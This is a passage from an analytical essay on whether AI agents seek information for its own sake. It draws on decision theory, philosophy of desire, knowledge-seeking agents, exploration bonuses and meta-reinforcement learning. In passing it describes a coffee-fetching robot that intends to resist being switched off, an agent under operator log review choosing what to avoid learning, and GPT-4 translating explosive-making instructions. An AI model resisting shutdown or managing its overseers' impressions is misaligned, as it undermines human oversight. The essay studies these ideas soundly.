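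Useless facts are very common, and this limits the convergence argument more than the time and effort of gathering information do. For nearly any goal, most of the files on a company's servers contain nothing that could change the agent's next choice. An agent repairing billing software and an agent scheduling deliveries both have reason to read some files, but rarely the same ones. Information that is useful for many goals is probably limited to a few general kinds, such as how the agent itself works, which tools it has, and what the people around it are likely to do.

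The fourth premise uses more resources, because working out what information is worth also takes computation. According to Omohundro, a rational system divides its resources so that a little more of them would do equal good in each of its parts, including its sense organs and memories. An agent following that principle would stop looking for information once the same effort did more good elsewhere, so the drives Omohundro describes don't give it a reason to seek information without limit.

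### When knowing does harm

Good's theorem assumes that nobody is watching the agent. Suppose the owner of the room sees everything and halves the prize for any agent that reads the sign. Then reading brings 5 − 1 = 4, while guessing still brings 5. The sign is just as accurate, but reading it now has a consequence apart from what the agent learns. Bostrom notes that the simple model leaves out, among other things, the transparency of agents to one another, and that an agent with commitments to keep or impressions to manage may do better without some knowledge. A language-model agent whose operators read its logs is in the same position when it considers opening a private folder.

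Learning something can harm an agent even when nobody punishes it for looking. Gallow describes an agent that wants only paperclips and faces a predictor that has studied its program and is never wrong. The agent will later have a chance to hand over 1 paperclip. If the predictor foresaw that the agent would do so, it has already given the agent 100. Before making that choice, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid being told the prediction.

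Gallow supposes that the agent follows evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. If the agent doesn't know the prediction, handing over the paperclip is good news, because it means that the 100 are already there. Once it knows the prediction, handing over the paperclip gains it nothing, so it will keep it, and the predictor will have foreseen this. The agent can therefore expect nothing if it learns the prediction, and 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 if it gives up 90 to stay ignorant. If it anticipates its later choice, it will give up the 90.

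Skyrms uses a similar puzzle to show that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory. An open box holds a thousand dollars. A closed box holds a million if a good predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. An agent that follows evidential decision theory refuses a free look inside the closed box, because it knows it would take both boxes after looking, and that would be a sign that the closed box is empty.

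These cases depend on strong assumptions about prediction and on the agent being unable to commit itself. If Gallow's agent could commit at the start to handing over the paperclip whatever it learned, it would give up nothing to stay ignorant and would end up with 99. Still, developers can inspect and test an AI agent far more thoroughly than anyone can inspect a person, so cases where knowledge harms the agent may be less unusual for AI agents than for people.

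### Goals drawn at random

Gallow also asks what we can predict about a superintelligent agent if we know nothing about its goals. Gallow treats the strength of the agent's desire for each possible world as a random draw, then works out which choices in a given decision are rational more often than others. If two plans have different consequences, randomly drawn desires favour each equally often. But Gallow does find some general biases, towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that allow more choices later, and, in many decisions, choices that preserve the agent's present desires. There is no general bias towards cognitive enhancement, which may even leave more to chance because the agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer.

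The doors suggest a more favourable answer for information-seeking. Suppose both doors are unbolted and reading the sign is free. Suppose also that how much the agent wants each complete course of events (where the prize was, whether the agent read the sign and which door it opened) is drawn independently from the same bell curve. The agent does better by reading the sign first in about 58 per cent of draws. If one door is bolted, the figure drops to 50 per cent. The 8-point difference comes entirely from being able to match the door to the sign, so it is an instance of the bias towards having more choices later.

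The effect is small because the random draws give the agent desires about reading that are as strong as its desires about everything else, and in many cases those desires favour not reading. If the agent doesn't care either way about reading, Good's theorem applies, and reading first is always at least as good as guessing. How widely the convergence argument holds therefore depends on how often agents strongly dislike looking things up. Gallow acknowledges, but sets aside, the worry that training an agent for a task makes some desires likelier than others. Ordinary training probably doesn't make agents averse to relevant information that is easy to get, in which case 58 per cent is much too low for them.

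Objections to other parts of the convergence thesis don't necessarily apply to information-seeking. For example, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if that is true, an agent could still have good reason to seek information before acting, such as by reading a sign before choosing a door.

### Agents that share what they learn

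Even when information is valuable, an agent may not have to collect it itself. One reply to Soares's essay *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* says that curiosity depends on particular circumstances. The environment has to be novel enough for learning to be useful, but predictable enough for learning to be possible. The creature has to remember what it finds and live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort, which would explain why the young are more curious than the old and why plants are not curious at all. Many artificial agents avoid some of these constraints because they can copy one another's experience directly and learn from records of people, including many videos of people making mistakes.

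Agents can gain more from exploring when they share what they learn. Suppose 1,000 agents each choose once between the familiar option and the untried one. If they share nothing, each should take the familiar 0.6, for a total of 600. If they pool their results, one agent can try the other option first while the rest wait to see what happens. Their expected total is then 799.7, the same as for a single agent with 1,000 choices, and only the first agent takes a risk.

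The reply also suggests that such a population may explore best if each agent commits completely to one theory of how the world works and acts on it until it succeeds or fails, with the population learning from the outcome. This may look like the opposite of curiosity, because no single agent would seek information, though the information would be as valuable as before. This possibility weakens any prediction that a capable agent will be inquisitive in its own behaviour. It applies less to an agent repairing one company's software, because its copies elsewhere don't know what is in that company's files.

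### From useful to valued

These objections narrow the claim to a conditional one. An agent with a goal has a reason to seek information if it can learn something that might change what it does, and if it would gain more from the better choice than it would lose by finding out. Capable agents in unfamiliar surroundings will often meet these conditions, whatever their goals. The reason is only as strong as the expected gain, and it disappears when the information can no longer affect a choice.

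The calculations above don't show that the agent will value knowledge as an end, because the value of information in each one came from the prize or the payments. If the prize were worth 0, the sign would be worth 0 too. Bostrom states that the formal model assumes knowledge has no value of its own, so the model can't show that an agent values knowledge for its own sake. He also warns against assuming that a superintelligence will have scientific curiosity among its final values, since it might value only calculating the digits of pi.

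A purely instrumental agent would even have some reason not to acquire a taste for information. Suppose it altered itself so that reading any sign was worth an extra 2 to it. It would then read the sign even when it was already 95 per cent confident, losing 0.5 by the standard of its original goal, and even when the left door was bolted, losing 1. The taste would serve the original goal only if the occasional wasted walk harmed that goal less than working out the value of each piece of information. That may well be true of agents with limited computing power, but a habit of reading signs would save the same effort without making the agent value anything new.

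We can infer that an agent will value knowledge from its having reason to seek it only if we also assume that agents come to value what they regularly have reason to pursue. Sometimes they do, as when a miser first wants money for what it buys and later wants it for its own sake. But Bostrom, who dislikes the word "drive" for instrumental goals, observes that most people in modern societies have good reason to fill out a tax return, yet nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

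## What wanting information for its own sake would mean

It is hard to say exactly what changes when a miser comes to want money for itself, though most people recognise the change. It is harder still to say what the same change would be in a trained agent that comes to want information for itself. Three criteria are worth testing: whether the agent still wants the information when it has no further use for it, what functions as a reward in the agent's learning, and what someone would have to guarantee before a different action became just as good for the agent.

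### Removing every further use

In *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard separates the source of a thing's goodness from the way people value it. Goodness is intrinsic if its source is the thing itself and extrinsic if its source is something else. Value is final if people value the thing as an end and instrumental if they value it as a means. A terminal seeker values information as an end, whether or not information is intrinsically good.

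The natural test for final value is to remove every further use of the information and see whether the agent still wants it. The room with the bolted door is meant to do this, but the prize is behind one of two doors, and opening the right one shows the agent where the prize is even if it never read the sign. An agent that only wanted to end up knowing where the prize is would therefore not need the sign. To fix this, the sign could also give the age of the building, which has no bearing on the prize and which the agent cannot learn in any other way.

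As before, the prize is worth 10 and the walk to the sign subtracts 1. Suppose one agent also values knowing the building's age at 3. With the left door bolted, this agent expects 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 if it reads the sign and 5 if it doesn't, so it reads the sign. An agent that cares only about prizes still does better to go straight to the door.

Passing this test is not quite enough to show that an agent wants information for its own sake, because a cached seeker also reads the useless sign, but out of routine. The other two criteria are meant to specify what makes the reading express a desire.

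Failing the test may not be conclusive either. Korsgaard observes that people choose some things, such as enamelled frying pans, partly for their own sake but only on condition that they are useful. A cook may love a beautiful pan for itself, yet lose interest in it if nobody could ever cook with it. An agent could likewise value knowing a building's layout for its own sake, but only while it worked there. Such an agent is not a terminal seeker in the sense defined earlier, since it would give up nothing for information that served no other goal. This strict definition is useful in practice because an agent that loses interest in useless information behaves like an instrumental seeker in the cases where the difference matters most.

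### What functions as a reward

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) identifies desire with reward, and treats acting to get something and feeling pleased at getting it as typical effects of wanting it. On this theory, an agent wants something as an end if its representation of that thing functions as a reward, by contributing to a learning signal that strengthens the behaviour that preceded the signal. In people, Schroeder associates this signal with the brain's dopamine system.

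The philosopher Jennifer Nagel gives a similar account of curiosity in *Knowledge and surprise* (2023). She argues that curiosity is a desire for knowledge, and that it works because surprise functions as a reward for curious animals. The two claims fit together because animals learn by correcting failed predictions, so surprise usually leads to knowledge. But if surprise is the reward, Schroeder's theory seems to imply that the animal wants surprise, and that knowledge is only a regular result.

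The theory also has to be careful about what it counts as a reward. Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn from a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, and V(s) and V(s′) are the agent's estimates of its return before and after the latest step. Suppose an agent that cares only about prizes is about to guess, and so expects 5, when it happens to see the sign's arrow and now expects 10. With r at 0 and γ at 1, δ is 5, so even before it receives any reward, the agent learns to look at signs. If everything that raised δ counted as a reward, every useful piece of information would be an end in itself, so the theory has to count only what enters through r. A programmer can tell r from the value estimates in the code, but a trained network need not keep them separate.

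Deployed agents raise a bigger problem, because developers often stop updating a network's weights after training. Nothing then functions as a reward for the network in this sense, so the theory implies that it wants nothing as an end, even if it still finds prizes expertly. A defender could appeal instead to what would function as a reward if learning resumed, but that depends on the learning algorithm, and developers could attach different algorithms to the same network. The reward theory seems better suited to animals and to agents still in training than to a fixed policy.

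### What the agent intends

A definition based on guarantees avoids this difficulty, because it concerns how the agent chooses. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still want to start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

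In the room with both doors unbolted, the agent that cares only about prizes expects 9 if it reads the sign first and 5 if it opens a door at once. If it were sure to get the prize either way, opening a door at once would bring 10, more than the 9 from reading the sign, so it intends to get the prize. The same holds if it were sure to learn the prize's location without the walk, so it also intends to learn the location.

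Ward and colleagues designed the definition to count means as well as ends. Under this definition, a robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans and to resist attempts to switch it off, because it could skip either step if someone guaranteed its result.

The agent that also wants to know the building's age requires a refinement, because no single guarantee is enough to make it skip the sign. Reading first brings this agent 10 + 3 − 1 = 12. The alternative is to open a door at once:

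| What the agent is sure to get without reading | Value of opening a door at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| The building's age | 8 |
| The prize | 10 |
| Both | 13 |

Only the last figure is at least 12. Ward and colleagues therefore let the guarantee cover a set of outcomes, provided that no smaller set would be enough. By this test, the agent intends both outcomes.

Their final refinement concerns chance. Compared with opening the left door at once, reading the sign gains the agent the prize only when the prize is on the right. When it is on the left, the agent would have found it anyway. The guarantee should cover no more cases than it needs to, so in this comparison the agent intentionally gets the prize only when it is on the right. Formally, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative and U the agent's total utility. The agent intends the outcomes in a set Y if

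E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_Y]

where U_Y is its utility when those outcomes turn out as they would have under π, in a chosen set of cases. No smaller set of outcomes or cases may satisfy the inequality.

We can separate ends from means by combining this definition with the removal test. We guarantee the prize, then check whether the agent still reads the sign and still intends to learn what it says. The agent that cares only about prizes now gets 9 by reading and 10 by not reading, so it stops. The other agent gets 12 by reading and 10 by not reading, so it continues. If we also guaranteed that it would learn the building's age, it would get 13 by not reading and would stop, so it intends to learn the age. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of causes runs from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. The chain from learning the prize's location to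 utility passes through the choice of door and the prize, while learning the building's age affects utility directly.

Intention in this sense depends on the agent's beliefs, so an agent that hasn't noticed the bolt still reads to get the prize.

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, based on whether the agent changes its policy when someone fixes the outcome. If somebody posted the sign's contents at the entrance, a terminal seeker would have no reason to walk to the sign, but a cached seeker might walk there anyway. They prove that this version agrees with the belief-based one if the agent chooses optimally under every such intervention and changes its policy only when doing so is strictly better. Few trained agents are likely to meet these conditions exactly.

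A guarantee can also change more than the experimenter intended. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it translated them. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 translated the text so that the user would learn to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made clear what the instructions were for, or may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. This problem is especially likely in tests of information-seeking, because telling an agent that it will get some information already gives it information.

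### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent reads every manual in a building because its operators may later give it new tasks. It is an instrumental seeker that plans far ahead, since it would have no reason to read the manuals if any later task were guaranteed to go well. If we removed only the manuals' present uses, it would look like a terminal seeker, because none of its present goals requires them. If a fact would be worth 5 once it became useful, learning it now at a loss of 1 is worthwhile when the chance of that happening is above 20 per cent.

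The other approaches can classify this agent differently. If its designers made learning facts rewarding in itself, because facts tend to be useful later, on Schroeder's theory the agent wants the facts as an end. Nagel also reports the philosopher Peter Carruthers's proposal that people appraise questions they are curious about against their long-standing interests, and instrumental questions against their current goals. By that standard the reader of manuals might count as curious. But a long-standing interest can be in something other than knowledge, such as doing one's job well, so Carruthers's distinction doesn't separate ends from means.

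Another agent wants relief from uncertainty. It reads the sign even when the sign is useless, so it passes the removal test. But if a confident guess would satisfy it equally well, its goal is certainty, and information is only one way to get it. Nagel points out that one can be certain of something false but cannot know it. So whether this agent wants knowledge depends on whether it would be satisfied by a false answer it was certain of. Laurent Orseau, who designed several of the agents described below, gives a more extreme example in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. An agent that wanted only to predict its observations could jump into a trap where it would observe the same thing whatever it did. Its predictions would then be perfect, and it would have nothing left to learn.

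An agent may also want the answer to a single question. Ady and colleagues call this specific curiosity, and one property they list is that it ceases once satisfied. A reader who wants to know who committed the murder in a novel can satisfy that curiosity by reading on or by asking a friend who has finished the book. If the reader has no use for the answer, the desire is terminal but very narrow. An agent that wanted to know only the building's age would ignore a folder of staff emails, and would ignore the sign too after reading it. Someone who tested it with the emails would wrongly conclude that it never seeks information as an end.

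The opposite case is an agent that wants novelty but doesn't care whether it learns anything. Ady and colleagues trace a similar distinction to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who separated exploring to learn something specific from exploring to relieve boredom or increase stimulation. The novelty seeker passes the removal test, and new sights may function as rewards for it. But it would value new sights just as much if it were sure to learn nothing from them, so any learning is a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. It values novelty, rather than information, as an end. Engineers who tried to build curious agents have often built novelty seekers by mistake.

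### Agents whose utility is information

Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents are the clearest engineered examples of terminal information-seeking, because their utility is information by definition. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), proposed an agent whose goal is to explore its world completely, without any reward from outside. It considers many hypotheses ν about how its environment works and gives each a weight w_ν, which is the probability that the hypothesis is true. Its probability for an observation e is then the weighted average

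ξ(e) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(e)

where ν(e) is the probability of e if ν is true. The early designs had one of two utility functions:

u_Square = −ξ(e)

u_Shannon = −log ξ(e)

Both make an observation more valuable the less likely the agent thought it was. In a world without chance, this is a good way to learn, because an agent can be unsure what it will see only if it is unsure which hypothesis is true. If some events are random, though, it can also reward the agent for watching noise. Suppose a detuned television shows one of 1,000 equally likely patterns at each step. The Shannon agent gets about 10 bits from every pattern, indefinitely, but only 1 bit, once, from seeing the sign's arrow at even odds.

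Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this with an agent that does not treat noise as information. Its utility is the information gain, which is the fall in the entropy, or uncertainty, of its beliefs:

u_KL = Ent(w before e) − Ent(w after e), where Ent(w) = −Σ_ν w_ν log w_ν

For this agent, the sign's arrow is worth 1 bit at even odds, and an expected 0.29 bits if the agent is already 95 per cent confident in one door. Bolting the left door reduces the value of information to 0 but doesn't change these figures. The television is worth nothing once the agent knows that the patterns are random, because seeing another one wouldn't change the agent's beliefs about how the television works.

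Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), ran all three designs in small grid mazes. Each maze had a dispenser that randomly rewarded an agent standing on it 75 per cent of the time. When the agents knew everything about the maze except the dispenser's location, the Square and Shannon agents found the dispenser and stayed there, because it was the only source of unpredictable observations. The information-gain agent had nothing more to learn after finding it and wandered at random. When the agents also had to learn the maze's layout, the information-gain agent found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had explored more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440.

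This agent's utility is a fall in uncertainty, but in these models it makes no practical difference whether it wants information or only certainty, because it changes its beliefs only by Bayes' rule and so cannot expect to become certain without evidence. An agent of the same design that could edit its own beliefs could lower its uncertainty more easily that way. The original agent does resist some other kinds of self-deception. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave four kinds of agent a "delusion box" that let the agents control their own observations. The box undermined the goals of the agents that sought reward, a set goal or accurate predictions, but the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as intended. Orseau explains to Muehlhauser that an agent cannot learn anything from observations it has faked, because it already knows what it put there.

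The information-gain agent passes the removal test and intends to learn in Ward and colleagues' sense, but it is a possible counterexample to Schroeder's theory. The agent recomputes its policy at every step from its beliefs and its utility function, so gaining information doesn't strengthen the behaviour that led to it. If this agent wants knowledge as an end, then something can be wanted as an end without functioning as a reward in learning.

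### Exploration bonuses

Knowledge-seeking agents of this kind are theoretical models that require too much computation to run in large environments. Practical systems use exploration bonuses, which approximate novelty or information gain with something easier to compute. Designers can also have an algorithm learn the intrinsic reward, which the next section covers in its account of training.

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. If n(s) is the number of visits to state s, the bonus might be

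i = 1/n(s) or i = 1/√n(s)

On the hundredth visit, these give 0.01 and 0.1. Counting works badly when the agent sees images, because it rarely sees exactly the same image twice. "Pseudo-counts" deal with this by estimating a state's familiarity from its similarity to earlier states.

Another common bonus is the error in predicting what an action will lead to. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used

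i = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

where x_t is the current observation, a_t is the action, φ converts an observation into a shorter list of numbers, and f is a network that learns to predict that list for the next observation. They trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. One version scored more game points than an agent acting at random in 75 per cent of the Atari games, although it had never received any reward for points. In Breakout, hitting bricks made the remaining pattern harder to predict, and losing sent the agent back to a familiar starting screen, so the bonus favoured staying alive and breaking bricks. An observer would probably have guessed that the agent wanted to win.

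Random network distillation uses a prediction problem unrelated to the agent's actions. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a target network f whose weights are random and never change. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent meets. The bonus is its error:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output has no meaning, but f̂'s prediction error is small for observations like those it has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game where random play almost never earns a reward, one agent trained on this bonus alone found 21 rooms. With the game's reward added, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) instead draws the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus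 more consistent.

### The noisy television

Prediction-error bonuses have the same weakness as the Square and Shannon agents. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes an agent in a maze that contains a valuable goal, a television and a remote control. The agent can't predict what will appear when it changes the channel, so it earns a bonus each time and keeps changing channels instead of looking for the goal. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this failure in a simulated maze.

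The television shows that an observation can be hard to predict without being informative. It may be hard to predict because the agent has seen few others like it, in which case more experience will help, or because the outcome is random, in which case it won't. A prediction-error bonus rewards both kinds of observation. Nagel argues that if surprise functions as a reward, reinforcement learning will teach an agent to give up small surprises, such as coin flips, for larger ones later. That can happen when larger surprises are available, but a television with enough channels may offer the largest surprises in the maze.

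One remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning improvement in the agent's predictions. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a robot that chose the activities in which its predictions were improving fastest, and so avoided both what it could already predict and what it could not learn to predict. This is similar to rewarding information gain, but Burda and colleagues note that such measures require a lot of computation at scale.

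Another remedy is to predict only features of the world that the agent can affect, so that static earns no bonus. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that this method fails when the agent has a remote control, because the agent can then influence the noise. In random network distillation, the target always gives the same output for the same image, so f̂ can learn the correct outputs for the two sides of a coin even though nobody can predict the next toss. But a coin that the agent has seen many times then earns no bonus because it is familiar, whether or not the agent has learned anything about coins. The method solves the coin problem by rewarding novelty more accurately, so it still doesn't reward knowledge as such.

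### Why a bonus in training need not become a goal

An agent trained on a bonus that measured information gain perfectly would not necessarily want information. A knowledge-seeking agent uses its utility function to make every choice. Aslanides and colleagues note that their knowledge-seeking agents differ from a reward-maximising agent only in this function, so replacing it would change what the agent does at its next step. In random network distillation, by contrast, the target and predictor networks are separate from the policy network and produce a number that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the policy. Deleting both networks after training would not change the policy's choices.

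The policy may lack the information it would need to pursue novelty. Suppose it has no memory and receives the same image on its first and hundredth visits to a room. The bonus falls between the two visits because the predictor has learned, but the policy, once its weights are fixed, responds to both images in the same way. It can tend to enter rooms that were new during training, but it can't prefer rooms because they are new to it now. A policy with memory could keep track of where it has been, so it might acquire a lasting preference for novelty. It might instead learn only that exploring tends to lead to the task reward, or learn a set of routes that once earned the bonus.

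Ward and colleagues apply their test to CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level still ran to the end when experimenters placed the coin directly in front of it. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change its policy, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its policy under the same guarantee, which suggests that it intended to get the coin. An exploration bonus is formally the same kind of reward, so the same test applies. If an agent trained with a bonus keeps exploring when someone guarantees it everything it could discover, discovery was not its reason for exploring.

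## How training produces agents that seek information

An agent can learn to explore without an exploration bonus. If a task recurs and the agent can remember its earlier attempts, what it learns early helps it earn more reward later, so task reward alone can reinforce exploration. Meta-reinforcement learning relies on this when it trains one agent with memory on many related tasks, so that the agent learns how to learn each new one.

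### Exploring for task reward alone

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) tested which conditions this requires. Rentschler and Roberts trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to play simple games instead of writing text. In one game, a three-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chose among three options, or "arms", each of which gave a reward with a fixed but unknown probability. After each choice there was a 1 in n chance that the game would reset with new probabilities, so each bandit lasted n choices on average. In another game, Frozen Lake, the agent had to cross a small grid without falling into a hole, and earned more the faster it reached the goal. It attempted each grid n times on average.

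The training method was a form of Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the return from each possible action. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. The method does not reward novelty or make the agent act at random, although the training data came from games played at random. Rentschler and Roberts used a scale on which 0 is the average score of random play and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the best choice.

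| Average repetitions of each task (n) | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

The agent's memory mattered as much as repetition. It consisted of the agent's most recent tokens, the units in which a language model reads its input. When n was 30, the bandit score was 0.70 with 1,024 tokens, 0.55 with 64, and −0.05 with 32. In Frozen Lake, where each attempt takes up more tokens, the score had already dropped to 0.12 with 256 tokens.

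Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration emerges only if tasks recur and the agent has enough memory. Their scores support a weaker conclusion, because they measure reward and not exploration. When n is 1, the agent faces a new bandit at every choice, so no strategy can beat chance on average, and an agent would score about 0 whether it explored constantly or never. The drop to 0.04 therefore shows that exploring had stopped being useful, but not that the agent had stopped exploring. Rentschler and Roberts also filled the agent's memory with records of random play before each test. Any records from the same bandit would have given the agent information it didn't have to seek.

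The agent's movements in Frozen Lake are more direct evidence. Over ten trials on one grid, it wandered near the start in its first three attempts and often fell into holes. In later attempts it mostly followed routes to the goal and almost never fell in. In some other trials it never found the goal, or found it early by luck and then stopped exploring.

Rentschler and Roberts also trained some agents to estimate only the reward from the current attempt, ignoring all later ones. This should have removed any reason to explore, since learning about an arm is useful only for later choices. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.41 in Frozen Lake but barely changed in the bandit, where the agent's choices still varied widely at first and settled down as it gained experience.

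The proposed explanation involves Thompson sampling, a standard method of exploration. An agent using it draws one plausible value for each arm from its beliefs, then picks the arm with the highest draw. Draws for an unfamiliar arm vary widely, so that arm sometimes has the highest one. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that their network's estimates vary with the exact contents of its memory, in a way that resembles these draws. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling and acknowledge that they have no theory to establish it.

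If they are right, an agent can gather information without any motive for gathering it. In the earlier example, the familiar option is worth 0.6 and the untried one is worth either 1 or 0. An agent using Thompson sampling draws 1 for the untried option half the time, so it tries that option half the time, even on its last choice, when the information is useless. The agent gives no weight to what it will learn, though its behavior resembles a taste for novelty. The behavior isn't cached information-seeking either, because the training never credited a choice with its later benefits.

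The agents that did learn from later rewards are harder to interpret because their estimate for each arm combines the reward they expect now and the benefit of knowing more later in a single number. A network could compute that number from how the information would improve its later choices, which would make it an instrumental seeker. It could follow a cached rule, such as trying each arm a few times and then staying with the best. Or it could add a fixed amount for any arm it knew little about, which is closer to valuing information as an end.

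The training did little to favor one of these over another. Because the chance of a reset was the same after every choice, the agent could expect n more choices with the same bandit however long it had been playing. It never knew that a choice was its last. So the experiment shows that an agent can learn to explore without a bonus, but not which motive, if any, this agent learned.

### When reward teaches an agent not to explore

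Training on task reward can also fail to produce exploration, even when exploring is the best policy. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) traced one such failure to the start of training, when the agent cannot yet use what it finds.

The familiar and untried options show how this happens. The earlier totals for ten choices, 7.7 for trying the untried option first and 6 for never trying it, assume that the agent then always picks the better option. An untrained agent doesn't. If it picks the better one with probability q on each of its nine remaining choices, its expected total is

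0.5 + 9[0.8q + 0.3(1 − q)] = 3.2 + 4.5q

which is more than 6 only if q is above about 0.62. An agent that chooses at random after its first try expects 5.45, so training teaches it to leave the untried option alone. Once it does that, it has no chance to learn how to use the results of exploring, and it remains stuck.

Norman and Clune demonstrated this with a bandit in which one arm always gave a better reward than the average arm, though not the best available. An agent trained by RL², a standard method of meta-reinforcement learning, collected an average reward of 56, while Thompson sampling collected 123. In two harder domains, the leading methods of the time scored close to zero. One of them, HyperX, did so despite a novelty bonus that faded out during training. When Norman and Clune changed two of the three domains so that exploring didn't require giving up reward early on, the same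 methods did much better.

The proposed remedy, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploit policy learns to get as much reward as it can from what is already in memory. The explore policy learns to produce experience that helps the exploit policy do better, regardless of how much reward it collects itself. After training, the designers choose how many episodes to spend exploring before switching to the exploit policy. Together, the two policies collected a reward of 128 in the bandit task.

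The result is about how certain methods train, and doesn't limit what trained agents can learn. It does give one reason a drive to explore might help. An agent that explored for the sake of exploring would continue while this lowered its total reward, and would still be exploring when it became able to benefit. First-Explore gets the same advantage without such a drive, because it trains its explore policy only on later success at the task. But the explore policy would never stop exploring on its own, because the designers decide when it stops.

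### What a limited learner should want

A more general argument for giving agents a drive to explore comes from the optimal reward problem. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, posed it by separating the standard by which someone judges an agent from the reward the agent learns from. In evolution the standard is reproductive fitness, and in engineering it is whatever the designer wants. If F(h) is the score of an agent's whole history h by that standard, the optimal reward function is

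r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

where the expectation is over the environments the agent might face and the histories it would have in them if it learned from r. One might expect r* simply to reward whatever F counts. Often it doesn't, because the agent is a limited learner and r affects how it learns.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated animal lived on a grid with two boxes. A closed box held food, but the animal had to open the box and eat at once, before the food escaped. The researchers measured fitness only by meals eaten, and searched 54,000 reward functions for the one that produced the highest fitness. In one version of the experiment, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the animal's life. The best reward function for that version penalised a hungry animal by 0.05 at most times but only by 0.01 just after it had opened a box. The animal therefore learned to open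 boxes long before they held food, and began eating as soon as food appeared. Animals that learned only from meals had to start learning from scratch at that point.

Singh and colleagues describe the early box-opening as play or exploration, and call it a primary reward, meaning one fixed from the start of life. An animal learns to value a secondary reward because it predicts something else. In the room with two doors, a learning agent comes to value the sign as a secondary reward, and that value would fade if prizes stopped coming. The animal's reward for opening boxes persisted through 10,000 steps without a meal. But the search covered only rewards based on hunger and the state of the boxes, so it could not have found a reward for information itself.

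Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, came closer to that. Their agent hunted worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. Each time it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it, and it had no memory of where it had looked. Sorg and colleagues let the reward include a bonus for actions the agent had not recently taken in the same place, and searched for the best weights.

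| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 6 |
| Reward for eating only | 0.009 |
| Best combined reward | 75 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 115 |

The best combined reward weighted the extra amount nearly seven times as heavily as eating. The agent ate far more worms with this reward than when it was rewarded only for eating, and this advantage didn't diminish with experience. Because new worms kept appearing in unknown places, it was best for this agent to keep exploring indefinitely.

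Like the knowledge-seeking agents described earlier, these agents use their reward function to plan ahead, so whatever it rewards is one of their ends. They pursued novelty and gained information only as a by-product, but the result shows that a designer who cares only about worms can have good reason to build an agent that cares about something else.

When an agent cannot learn to understand part of its world, an aversion to that part may be more useful than curiosity. In another experiment, part of the grid was a dark room where the agent could not tell two squares apart. When rewarded only for eating, it kept stepping in and out of one side of the room, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward included a strong penalty for places where the agent's predictions kept failing, and only a weak reward for trying unfamiliar actions. With this reward, the agent took the longer route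 around the room and went from eating about 14 worms per 1,000 steps to 90, almost the best possible.

The benefit also depends on how limited the agent is. When Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan, the extra reward helped most at intermediate depths. It made no difference to an agent that didn't plan at all, or to one that could plan eight or more steps ahead, which was enough to find the best route from anywhere. They conjecture that this pattern holds generally, and that an agent without limits would need only its designer's reward. If so, the case for a built-in drive weakens as agents become more capable.

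### A drive, a routine or a calculation

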